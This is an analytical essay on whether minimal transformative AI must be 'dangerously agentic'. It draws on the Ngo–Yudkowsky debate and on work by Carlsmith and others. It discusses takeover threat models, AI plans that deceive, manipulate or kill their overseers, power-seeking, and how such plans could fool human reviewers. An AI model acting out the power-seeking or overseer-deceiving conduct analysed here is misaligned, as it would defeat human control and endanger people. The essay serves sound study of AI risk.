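# What "dangerous agency" means in the debate over the weakest transformative AI

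## The question, and why "agentic" does not settle it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed that definition in 2016. The philosopher Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that this definition describes a result and leaves open what kind of system would produce it. People who want to know what such a system would be like therefore tend to start from tasks. A transformative task is one that would change the world on a very large scale if completed, such as automating most scientific research. Minimal transformative AI is the weakest AI system able to do such a task.

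The debate focuses on the weakest transformative AI because many researchers hope that early systems will help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. That plan works best if people can handle the first AI strong enough to help much with ordinary precautions. Others doubt that any such stage exists. They think an AI that can do work of that size could already take control away from its developers. Their view, called the necessity claim here, is usually shortened to "minimal transformative AI must already be dangerously agentic." "Dangerous" means that a mistake in the system's aims or supervision could lead to irreversible harm, not that harm is certain.

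Supporters and critics of the necessity claim use "agentic" in at least five senses. The claim is close to obvious in some of these senses and quite doubtful in others.

### The 2021 exchange

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length in two text conversations on Discord in September 2021. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks alignment is extremely difficult. Ngo, an AI researcher, was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment work. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited, with summaries that Ngo and Soares wrote between sessions. Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any one point in the logs as his main idea, since what he talks about depends on where the other person gets stuck.

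He began with the situation he expects the first powerful AI to face. In the best case, only a few groups will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human competence, for three months to two years. After that, he expects so many groups to have it that one of them makes it powerful enough that it destroys the world. Someone with early access therefore has to use it to prevent this, through what he calls a pivotal act. His stock example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He says he has no plan to do this and has something easier to align in mind, but uses the example to convey how much power the act would take.

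Pivotal acts are a subset of transformative tasks. An AI that automated most of biology would transform medicine but would not stop rival AI projects. The distinction matters for claims about the weakest sufficient AI, because a harder task presumably needs a stronger AI. Ngo suggested a pivotal act of using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would take an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, which he considers more dangerous than one that designs nanomachines. He was much less worried about an AI that only produced machine-checkable proofs, which he said could plausibly be superhuman and yet "not agentic". He said he would switch to that plan immediately if anyone found a theorem whose proof would save the world, but he knows of no such theorem. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what it would take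 to save the world, and Ngo acknowledged this when he attributed some of it to geopolitics.

Early in the debate, Ngo thought it was plausible that people would build AIs much more intelligent than humans, in the sense of understanding the world, but much less agentic. He added that "agentic" was "quite underspecified here" and that it might be useful to dig into it. Yudkowsky replied that he would be very surprised to learn that problems that look like searching for an input whose result scores highly were not search problems. Three days later, in a written summary, Ngo described agency as "large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes".

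Those are two different properties, and the conversations covered others. Ngo asked whether an AI could do science without knowing that it is an AI in training. He also asked whether developers could get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. Taking over the world also came up throughout. Yudkowsky believes that deep links connect many of these properties, and he may be right, but each link is a factual claim that needs an argument.

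### The claim as two premises

Let T be a transformative task, and let D be whatever property "dangerously agentic" stands for. The necessity claim then rests on two premises:

- The ability premise: any AI able to do T has D.
- The danger premise: any AI with D is dangerous.

It follows that any AI able to do T is dangerous. If the ability premise holds for every plausible choice of T, the conclusion covers minimal transformative AI, whichever task turns out to be the easiest. (If it fails for even one transformative task, the weakest AI able to do that task may be safe. That is why Yudkowsky's concession about mathematics matters, and why it also matters that he knows of no theorem whose proof would be enough.)

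The argument is valid only if D means the same thing in both premises. Suppose T is to find cheap, workable designs for fusion power plants. An AI that does this has to search an enormous number of possible designs and pick out the ones with good predicted results, so the ability premise is plausible if D is the ability to search. An AI with stable aims about the distant future has a reason to get money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any such aim. So the danger premise is plausible if D is having long-term goals. But these are different meanings of D, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The fusion designer could be excellent at search, hand over its best design and have no aims about even the next year.

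A defender of the claim can repair this in two ways. One is to hold D fixed and defend both premises for it, as Yudkowsky does when he maintains that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself. The other is to add a bridge premise, that any AI with this much search ability will also have long-term goals. Soares has argued for something close to this premise for AIs that can do long, difficult tasks. Evidence about whether training on hard tasks produces lasting goals would help assess the bridge premise, but it has no direct bearing on whether search is dangerous without such goals.

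Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, found the same gap in the wider argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument starts from the premise that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, and its supporters give three reasons: goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and systems that are somewhat goal-directed may become more so over time. Grace objects that "goal-directedness" is vague, and that the three reasons may support different kinds of it, none of which need be the kind that makes a system dangerous. For example, a customer who pays for software to arrange a whole trip needs it to persist at the task only for an afternoon.

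An argument can keep D constant. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, starts from the observation that a person who hands over a problem often cannot specify every step in advance, so a useful system has to identify and initiate sub-goals of its own. The paper traces the distinctive risks of artificial agents to the same features, so one capacity appears in both premises. The conclusion is weaker, however, because a system can be "a source of risk" without being able to take control from its developers.

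### Five things people mean

The senses of "agentic" that recur in this dispute are these:

- General search capability is the ability to find, across many domains, actions or plans that score well on a given measure of outcomes.
- Coherent long-term goals are stable aims about the distant future that shape a system's behaviour across many situations.
- Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI, of how people train and test it, and of what situation it is in, together with the ability to use that knowledge.
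- Planning against overseers is choosing actions partly because they mislead or disable the people who supervise the system.
- Autonomous resource acquisition is obtaining money, computing power, access or influence without a request to do so and without human help.

The definitions don't require these properties to occur together. People often have one without another. A fraudster can scheme against an auditor this week with no aims for the next decade, and a monk can have lifelong aims without acquiring anything. Whether the properties occur together in AI systems is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from pair to pair.

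### Three distinctions that apply to all five

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and disposition is what it tends to do. In a 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith treats the ability to plan and behaviour that actually results from planning as separate conditions. He notes that a large language model might be able to plan without any plan behind its output. Yudkowsky's favourite analogy is also about capability. He says that nobody can build an AI that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, although one could try to build an AI that can drive blue cars and refuses to. Even if the analogy is right, it doesn't show that a given system will drive the blue car. A danger premise about capability alone needs a further reason to think that the system will use the capability.

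A model is the trained network alone, and a system is the network with its tools, memory, instructions and any other agents it works with. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, judged that ChatGPT fell short of even minimal autonomy because it acted only when someone prompted it. He also judged that language models lack efficacy, meaning the power to affect the world without someone else's mediation, unless somebody augments them. But a programmer can supply both properties without changing the network, by giving the model a web browser and running it in a loop that prompts it again after every step. In 2021 Soares drew a related distinction between an AI that writes plans for people to follow and an AI that carries out its own plans. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference is real and added that one line of code could turn the first kind into the second. Carlsmith allowed in 2021 that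 agency can also emerge from a collection of many systems, none of which does this sort of planning alone. So the ability premise can be false of models and true of systems, and customers may add the agency that a developer kept out of the model.

The remaining distinction is between what is necessary in principle and what is true of the first such AI that people are likely to build. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the necessity claim, but he rejects its "must" and makes only the second kind of claim. When Ngo, paraphrasing him, said that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky replied, "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He claimed that the first AGI within reach of our technology is liable to work in certain easier and simpler ways. Ngo later summarised him as holding that no training regime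 yields a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem itself. Yudkowsky limited this to the training regimes that people come up with first, in the months or couple of years before somebody else destroys the world. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that thinks two plus two is five.

He defends the forecast that the first AI able to do T, built by the methods then at hand, will probably have D. A paper design for a powerful but non-agentic AI scientist refutes, in principle, the claim that D is necessary. It does much less to undermine the forecast, unless there is also reason to think that someone will build that design before the easier and more dangerous kind. But a forecast becomes less likely with each uncertain step. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the first AI able to do T has a 90% chance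 of strong general search, that such an AI has an 80% chance of also having long-term goals, and that an AI with both has an 80% chance of being dangerous. The chance of danger by that route is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, which is alarming but does not mean that the AI must be dangerous. The percentages also have to describe the systems that people would actually build for T, which may be unusual among systems that search well.

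In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith expects AI agents with most of the ingredients of power-seeking to be the default path, because companies want AI that works like a good employee, and a good employee has those ingredients. He also thinks it is likely possible to get a large amount of useful cognitive labour from AIs that lack them. These views are compatible because the first is a prediction about what companies will build and the second is a judgement about what they could build.

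### What the published lists include

Researchers have often split agency into parts but have never agreed on the result. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that "AI agent" still has no widely accepted definition. They note that OpenAI uses the term for "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic uses it for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Neither definition requires long-term goals or situational awareness. Lassiter and Bent's own survey uses five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency across memory, context and intent).

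Ngo had offered a list of his own in 2020, a year before the exchange with Yudkowsky. It has six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, the understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it;
- planning, which means considering many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism, which in this debate means choosing by predicted results, a more general idea than the ethical theory of that name;
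- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are distant in space and time;
- coherence, or internal unity behind the plan judged best;
- flexibility in adapting plans as circumstances change.

He noted that an AI could score high on some of these traits and low on others. He also pointed out that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence. If so, the danger premise can fail even for an AI with all six traits, because the content of its goals matters too.

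Carlsmith's 2021 report defines three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A text generator that completes the phrase "an excellent business plan" does not count as an agentic planner if it isn't choosing its words to further some objective. Carlsmith warned that unclear concepts in this area are among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

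By 2025 he had replaced the three properties with three groups of prerequisites for power-seeking:

- The agency prerequisites are the ability to plan, behaviour driven by planning, enough coherence to see a plan through, and consideration of plans that involve "going rogue", his term for seeking power in problematic and unintended ways.
- The motivation prerequisites are some concern for outcomes in the world and a time horizon long enough for power to be worth getting.
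- The incentive prerequisites are that going rogue comes out ahead overall, given how good the AI's best alternative is, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how averse it is to failing.

Dung lists five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons one can reflect on). He treats them as a profile, so there may be no answer to which of two systems is "more agentic".

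Against the five senses, the lists line up roughly like this:

| | Ngo, 2020 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith, 2025 | Dung | Lassiter and Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search capability | planning, consequentialism, flexibility | agentic planning | agentic planning | planning, goal-directedness | goal-directed behaviour (in part) |
| Coherent long-term goals | scale, coherence | none | outcome focus, time horizon, execution coherence | planning (in part) | temporal coherence (in part) |
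| Situational awareness | self-awareness (in part) | strategic awareness (in part) | implied by considering rogue options | none | none |
| Planning against overseers | none | none | rogue options, incentives (in part) | none | none |
| Autonomous resource acquisition | none | none | none | none | none |
| Outside the five senses | none | advanced capability | planning-driven behaviour | autonomy, efficacy, intentionality | environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy |

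Some of the gaps are deliberate. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that an agentic planner's objectives need not be long-term or constant. Self-awareness as Ngo defines it does not include knowing about training and tests. A system could do well on every dimension in Dung's list, or in Lassiter and Bent's, without knowing that it is an AI.

Other lists omit different things. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence to measure agency separately from intelligence, so it omits general search by design. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), the source of Dung's account of planning, includes underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how. That is close to search, but the list omits situational awareness. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency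 for advanced AI systems* (2026) sorts agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This may help a court decide who is liable, but it covers none of the five senses.

Even lists that share a word can classify the same system differently, without any dispute about how it behaves. Dung counts a sufficiently complex language model trained only to predict text as having a goal, because the easiest way to predict what it does is to assume it aims to predict accurately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies such a model as not goal-directed, because it has no preference between outcomes until developers train it further on instructions and human ratings.

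The row for resource acquisition is empty and the row above it nearly empty because most of these lists name ingredients of agency, whereas scheming against a supervisor and amassing computing power are conduct. Carlsmith's 2025 list comes closest to filling these rows because it gives prerequisites for such conduct. The choice of row also determines which premise needs more argument. If D is general search, the ability premise is fairly easy to believe, and the danger premise needs more support. If D is planning against overseers, the danger premise hardly needs defending, and the hard question is why designing a power plant should require an AI to deceive anyone.

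## General search capability

Yudkowsky maintains that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself, and his definition of search includes almost nothing that people associate with an agent. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversations, he describes a kind of problem with three parts: a set of possible inputs, a function r that turns each input x into a result r(x), and a function s that scores results. Solving the problem means finding an x that makes s(r(x)) large. For a drug designer, x is a molecule, r(x) is what the molecule does in a patient, and s might reward a shrinking tumour and penalise damage to anything else.

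This definition does not require the solver to want anything, except perhaps in the behaviourist sense of reliably steering towards a result. It also covers some very modest systems, so the word "general" matters. A search is strong if it finds the rare inputs that score very highly, and broad if it works in many domains. Yudkowsky attributes breadth to the ability to learn new domains. Natural selection never trained people to breathe underwater or fly into space, for example, but they worked out how to do both.

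### Where the search happens

Ngo tried to identify which parts of a mind do the searching, and offered the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that recognises patterns without search. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. He argued that a whole cat does search, because its limbs end up on the mouse even though the mouse can start from many different places. But much of that search may have happened in the past. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and afterwards it looks up the adjusted patterns. He warned that someone could inspect every neuron for search and never find it.

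That makes the definition awkward to test by examining a neural network's internals. Even if researchers find no component that compares options, the network may still be able to search in Yudkowsky's sense, since lookups tuned by past success can do the same job. If they do find one, in a chess network for example, they learn little about how broad its search ability is. A more direct test is to change the starting conditions and see whether the system still reaches the same result.

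Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't resemble the visual cortex and be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time to an outcome, and anything that produces good plans has solved a search problem, however it did so. Soares put the point in his notes as "the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He imagined a written plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it, because it contains very general methods for analysing competitors and exploiting their weak points. He argued that such a plan must contain ways of correcting course when something gets in the way, and that it is frightening whether or not an agent wrote it.

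Soares added that such a plan could have any target, which leaves room to disagree with his argument. A plan for eradicating malaria that adjusts to droughts and bad roads is a good plan, but it becomes dangerous if it also works around people who try to call it off. Soares thinks it is hard to get the first ability without the second, but that is a further claim about how people would obtain such plans.

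### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to imagine a superintelligence as a story character with convenient blind spots, so he asked them to imagine a malfunctioning time machine instead. The idea came from an unpublished story of his, in which every event inside a time loop had to lead back to the exact conditions that began it. That requirement alone led to a long series of unlikely events. It also meant that the people who built the machine died, because if they had lived, they would have stopped the traveller from going back or closed the loop too soon.

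The general version is the outcome pump, a device that emits whatever output will in fact bring about a specified outcome. The argument goes like this:

1. Somebody specifies an outcome, such as the existence of as many paperclips as possible.
2. The pump emits the output that leads to the most paperclips. It has no beliefs or desires.
3. Which output that is depends on how the world works. If instructions for nanomachines that kill the operators lead to more paperclips than any output that leaves the operators alive, the pump emits those instructions.
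4. An AI that is very good at finding outputs that lead to paperclips responds to the same facts about the world, so it will find similar outputs, whatever its internal workings.

Yudkowsky accepts that no AI could match the pump. Unlike a time machine, a superintelligence couldn't pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery without rigging the draw. He uses the comparison to set a minimum for what a superintelligence could achieve. If a person can think of a way to get a certain number of paperclips, a superintelligence pursuing paperclips should get at least as many, because it won't overlook a strategy that people can see.

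The thought experiment is a good argument that danger doesn't require a humanlike psychology. But step 3 assumes that the pump can emit anything at all and that its outputs are scored by what happens in the real world. Suppose instead that the pump can emit only legal chess moves, and that a program scores each one by simulating the rest of the game under the rules of chess. Then even a very powerful pump can only play good chess. If it can also send messages to the other player, and its score depends on winning the actual game, the best output might be a threat. So a strong search is dangerous when its outputs can affect enough of the world and its score depends on enough of what happens there. Inferring danger from strength therefore requires an argument that useful systems will meet both conditions.

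Ngo questioned step 4, asking why strong general search should be common among the systems that training could produce, when other kinds of system might also score well. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how hard developers optimise. Difficult problems contain many subproblems, and he thinks training will usually find one set of overlapping patterns that handles all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. He may well be right, but this is a claim about how training works, and the time machine gives no evidence for it.

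### The hypothetical planner

Ngo's most careful attempt to describe a safer searcher was a planner that makes plans only for hypothetical situations. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it returns a plan that would lead from one to the other. The plan would work if the situation were real, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the world around it. In his summary of the debate, Ngo wrote that such a planner does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. A consequentialist would also use its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its own goals.

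Yudkowsky agreed that the idea is coherent and that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous. He gave three reasons not to rely on it:

- Training might not produce it. Natural selection rewarded genetic fitness and produced people who care about many other things, so rewarding plans for imagined situations might produce a system that cares about more than imagined situations.
- Some plans might harm their readers. An output that would kill or mentally corrupt the operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the real operators.
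- Somebody can describe the actual world to the planner as its imagined situation. Nothing inside the planner changes, yet its output is now a powerful plan for the real world.

Yudkowsky takes the last of these to show that the danger was always in the structure of planning, not in an inner property of caring about reality.

Suppose a user describes an invented city with a malaria outbreak and asks for a plan to end it. The answer is harmless text. If the city is real, officials may carry out the plan, and if the scoring function counted only malaria cases, the plan might poison the reservoirs along with the mosquitoes. The plan might also manipulate the officials, depending on how it is scored. If the score assumes that officials carry out the plan exactly as written, misleading them would not raise the score. If the score depends on what would really happen after officials read the plan,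 a reassuring falsehood in the opening paragraph could raise it. Yudkowsky pointed out that this second kind of scoring commonly arises when developers select plans by whether people press "approve", because the system is then searching for outputs that get approval.

The planner also relies on someone else to carry out its plans. Yudkowsky told Soares that one line of code could remove this difference, but while it lasts it still helps, because a person has time to read the plan and can refuse it.

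That benefit shrinks if nobody can write the whole plan down in advance, and Soares later argued that nobody can for hard tasks, in a comment on Raemon's post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* A biologist who tried to write out a full research plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, including the new concepts that each surprising result would call for. Reasoners are a way to compress plans, Soares wrote, because one can say "do some science and digest the actual results". He concluded that a planner given such a task can only report that it found no plan, run out of memory and time, propose a plan in which some reasoner runs in real time, or ask for observations one at a time and return a next step that people can't easily interpret. The first two outcomes are useless, and in the other two a system is acting in the loop.

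Another commenter considered a chess beginner who faces the world champion with only a memorised script. Even if the scriptwriter could predict each of the champion's 40 moves with 98% confidence, the script would hold for the whole game only about 45% of the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). Soares allowed for exceptions. He thought curing cancer might need only an enormous amount of fast trial and error, though he knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy.

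### Red cars and blue cars

In Yudkowsky's analogy, an AI trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, because training finds patterns that work, and nearly the same patterns work for both. He offered two pieces of evidence that important skills are related in this way. Humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and they design cars anyway. And GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was more general, with a simpler architecture, than even he had predicted when he argued with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008.

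The analogy could support the conclusion that the AI already has the dangerous ability, or only that it is one small change away from having it, and these conclusions have different consequences. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversations, Yudkowsky sometimes claims only the second. He says an AI may never need to drive a blue car in order to drive red ones, but its abilities will be very close to blue-car driving if its thinking ever gets pointed that way. He also distinguishes whether an AI must model itself to do science from whether developers have built something that could easily stumble into modeling itself.

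How worrying a small change is depends on what the change is and who can make it. A user can change the hypothetical planner just by typing in a different description, while a programmer has to add some code to a model without tools. Ngo described a case where the gap might be wider: an AI trained to run scientific experiments over a few hours or days, which loses track of what it is doing when left running for a month. Yudkowsky thought this gap could also be small. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (small chunks of text) and then worked on about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo, and Yudkowsky said a hundredfold one wouldn't surprise him either. For an AI trained on eight-hour tasks, a tenfold increase would mean 80 hours of work, or two working weeks, and a hundredfold increase would mean 800 hours, or about five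 months.

If the second conclusion is right, some safeguards can work that would be useless against an AI that already has and uses the ability. For example, a company can control who changes a model's inputs, tools or running time, but not what a thief does with a copy of the model or what changes by accident during the next round of training.

The analogy also assumes that two skills are as alike as driving a red car and driving a blue car, but some pairs of human skills are less alike. Ngo said that people who don't understand how human abilities work will tend to lump those abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any thinking being could both see and hear. Whether the necessity claim holds therefore depends on whether, for example, designing drugs and outwitting governments are as closely related as driving cars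 of two colours or as distinct as seeing and hearing.

Ngo expected it to be easier to build an AI at Einstein's level in science than one at that level in taking over the world, because evolution optimised human brains hard for gaining power over other people and very little for science. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but thought people would overestimate how much easier. Ngo suggested measuring the pull towards danger by asking how much extra reward an AI that designs nanomachines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans were rewarded for making handaxes and scheming against each other, not for building reactors, yet the same genes turned out to let them build reactors. This is a good reason to doubt that the reward for a skill predicts whether the skill will appear. Ngo answered that people generalise so well because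 each generation has to learn everything afresh, which AI training need not imitate.

### How much selection a good plan takes

Raemon's post paraphrases an argument by the alignment researcher John Wentworth in which the danger depends even less on the AI's psychology. Wentworth considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plans near the top involve gaining resources and power, because those help with nearly everything. Most ways of gaining power conflict with human values, which are complicated and take a great deal of information to specify. So even an AI that only prints plans will mostly print bad ones, and the hard part is finding the rare good one.

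A commenter objected that "most" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to weight the plans. For an infinite list, the natural choice is to give more weight to plans with shorter descriptions. "Build a powerful reasoner and hand it the problem" is very short. The steps the reasoner would then take also form a plan, perhaps a harmless one, but that plan takes far longer to describe. On this reading, Wentworth's argument applies to tasks for which the direct plan takes much longer to describe than "build a reasoner".

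Other commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* asked how much the rarity of good plans matters. Selection is usually measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one plan out of N takes log₂ N bits. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits if 1 in 100 is good, and about 33 if 1 in 10 billion is. The commenter who calculated this saw no clear difference in kind between 7 and 33 bits. Someone who can tell good plans from bad can train a neural network to imitate those judgements, then train the AI to produce plans that the network rates as good.

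A critic asked what happens if each judgement takes ten hours of careful thought. At 1 good plan in 100, a reviewer would expect to read about 100 plans, which is 1,000 hours, or half a working year. At 1 in 10 billion, the reading would take about 11 million years. (The critic assumed 100 million plans and got roughly 100,000 years, which is hopeless enough.)

The first commenter replied that a reviewer can say which of two bad plans is better, or which part of a plan is wrong, instead of only judging a plan good or bad. In an earlier experiment, an AI learned to do a backflip from people's comparisons of its attempts, which let it improve step by step. If they had told it only whether it had succeeded, it would have had almost nothing to learn from.

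A combination lock shows why feedback on partial progress helps so much. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has 10 billion combinations, or about 33 bits. A thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try all of them. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 100 tries are enough. Both thieves need the same 33 bits, but the clicks provide them in far fewer tries. The disagreement is then about whether searching for a plan provides similar feedback. The critic thought that many problems don't provide it, and gave the example of reversing a hash function, a scrambling procedure designed so that a nearly correct guess looks no better than a random one. The first commenter thought that most problems in machine learning do. Plans for curing diseases are probably somewhere in between, since a drug that half works is informative but a half-right theory of a disease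 may not be.

The figures of seven and 33 were also only illustrations. The first commenter's own 50% interval for the amount of selection needed was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. The critic also worried that the AI might propose plans that rely on powerful reasoners because those are the plans that work. Penalising such plans could then make the AI much worse at its job. In response, the other commenter proposed minimising F(x) + c · A(x), where F(x) is the AI's original training loss, A(x) is a penalty for plans that people disapprove of, and c is a weight that developers can raise. Raising c shows developers how much performance they lose for each gain in approval, but it doesn't make that loss small.

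Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem than the time reviewing takes. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good plan and mistakenly accepts one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, the reviewer accepts 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. If there are 10 billion, the reviewer accepts 10,000 *harmful* plans for every good one, so the rarity of good plans matters. More checks would fix this if reviewers' mistakes were independent: a second, equally reliable reviewer would leave only one harmful plan for every 100 good ones. But a plan that misleads one careful reader about its side effects is likely to mislead the next one too. Comparisons don't solve this, because they help the AI find plans that reviewers prefer, including the ones they prefer by mistake.

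### Chess

A chess engine is a clear case of search in Yudkowsky's sense. It considers moves, uses the rules to work out the positions that follow, scores those positions and picks a move that leads to a high score. It beats every human player but threatens nobody. Running it on more computers makes it better at chess but not at anything else. So strength alone doesn't make a search dangerous, and the danger premise requires at least some breadth.

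Ngo used chess in this way against Wentworth's argument. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he suggested replacing "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed), founding a billion-dollar company, and so on up to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. He asked what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks.

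Several people answered that chess is safe because programmers can fully describe the world the engine operates in and state its goal exactly. A more general AI that knows about the world beyond the board could find other ways to win. One commenter imagined such an AI advising its user to ask the opposing grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, to signal that the user knew about an affair.

Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would do things like that, but he thought this was beside the point because such an AI would misbehave on almost any task. He asked instead how agentic the *first* AI that can do a given task has to be. For chess, the answer was "hardly at all". The same question is the right one to ask about minimal transformative AI, but the chess example isn't enough to answer it, because no one expects a transformative task to have rules as short as those of chess.

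### Proving theorems

Mathematics is harder than chess and still isolated from the physical world. When Ngo asked in 2021 whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, Yudkowsky did not rule it out, but they had different kinds of AI mathematician in mind. Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps by having one system set problems for another to solve. He expected that it could become far better than humans, in the sense of understanding mathematics more deeply than people do, without having any goals about the real world.

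In the Ngo and Yudkowsky logs, Yudkowsky describes a system that memorises an enormous number of simple proof patterns by playing against itself, and makes up for its lack of insight with the amount it remembers and the depth of its search. He thought such a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Human mathematics is full of goals, he said, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. An artificial mathematician would also need something to direct its search, like the outer program in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But such a program might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself, so he thought a superhuman prover need not be agentic, though he added that reality might turn out otherwise. He did not extend this conclusion to an AI that learned mathematics as humans do, because he thought the skills people use to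 prove theorems are close to the ones they use to manipulate each other.

The kind of AI that first proves a famous theorem may not be the only kind that could. Developers may use a general model that also works as an agent, which is neither of the mathematicians that Ngo and Yudkowsky described. Its success would be some evidence for the forecast form of the necessity claim, since Yudkowsky expects broad systems to be easier to build. It would be much weaker evidence that the task requires a broad AI, because companies build general models to serve customers who want help with many things. A fair comparison would require giving a specialised theorem prover the same computing power and expert guidance.

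Ngo defined agency, roughly, as having a comparative advantage in tasks like taking over the world. He observed that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is geared more towards building civilisations than towards mathematics. He hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would, by contrast, be comparatively bad at taking over the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed about theorem proving, having said that an AI trained on it would plausibly be relatively slow to generalise to taking over the world.

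Formal proofs also matter to the danger premise because a computer can check every step, while reviewers of cancer plans have no such check. No one has to trust the system that wrote the proof, and a persuasive but false argument will not pass.

### Science and medicine

Ngo hoped that science in general would resemble mathematics. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why it doesn't. People have to understand and judge the results. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model that world. It may also have to design experiments, which is itself a search for set-ups whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. He accepted that an AI which only analyses data from a particle collider it didn't build or run would be meaningfully less dangerous, but he couldn't think of a way to save the world with it.

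The danger from a powerful search depends heavily on what its outputs can affect. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* compared two systems for getting rid of cancer. The first outputs only a chemical mixture for doctors to inject. A mixture containing tiny robots that seize power and carry out research would technically be a solution, but it is so complicated that the search is far more likely to find a drug that works, or one that kills the patient along with the tumour. The second outputs a computer program that runs on a server. The program has to gain a good deal of influence just to reach the patients, so the step from there to gaining far too much is shorter. Another commenter imagined using unlimited computing power to test every arrangement of about 100 atoms in a simulated vacuum. This extraordinarily strong search could discover a lot of useful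 chemistry, but the simulation contains no people, so nothing in it would favour molecules that affect people's judgement.

The commenter who described the chemical mixture also thought there would always be commercial pressure for AI that interacts with the world more broadly. More ambitious tasks also favor more general AI. A better cancer drug would save many lives, but automating most scientific research means forming hypotheses and designing experiments in fields that nobody specified in advance, and it is hard to see how an AI could do that without general search. The ability premise is close to true by definition for that task, but it could easily be false for a narrower transformative task, such as finding a cheap fusion reactor design by simulating millions of candidates.

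## Coherent long-term goals

An AI that automates most scientific research has to search well, but it may not need goals of its own. "Having goals" means at least four things in this debate, and people often have some of them without the others. A wedding planner pursues a goal that somebody else gave her. She steers past obstacles, so when the florist goes bankrupt she finds another one. But her work doesn't depend on whether the couple will be happy in ten years, and next month she will work just as hard for a different couple. The four things are:

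- Pursuing an assigned goal means acting so as to complete a task that somebody else set.
- Steering past obstacles means still reaching the goal when something goes wrong that nobody planned for.
- Caring about distant outcomes means choosing actions partly for their effects months or years later.
- Keeping the same aims across contexts means working towards the same ends whatever the current task, conversation or instructions.

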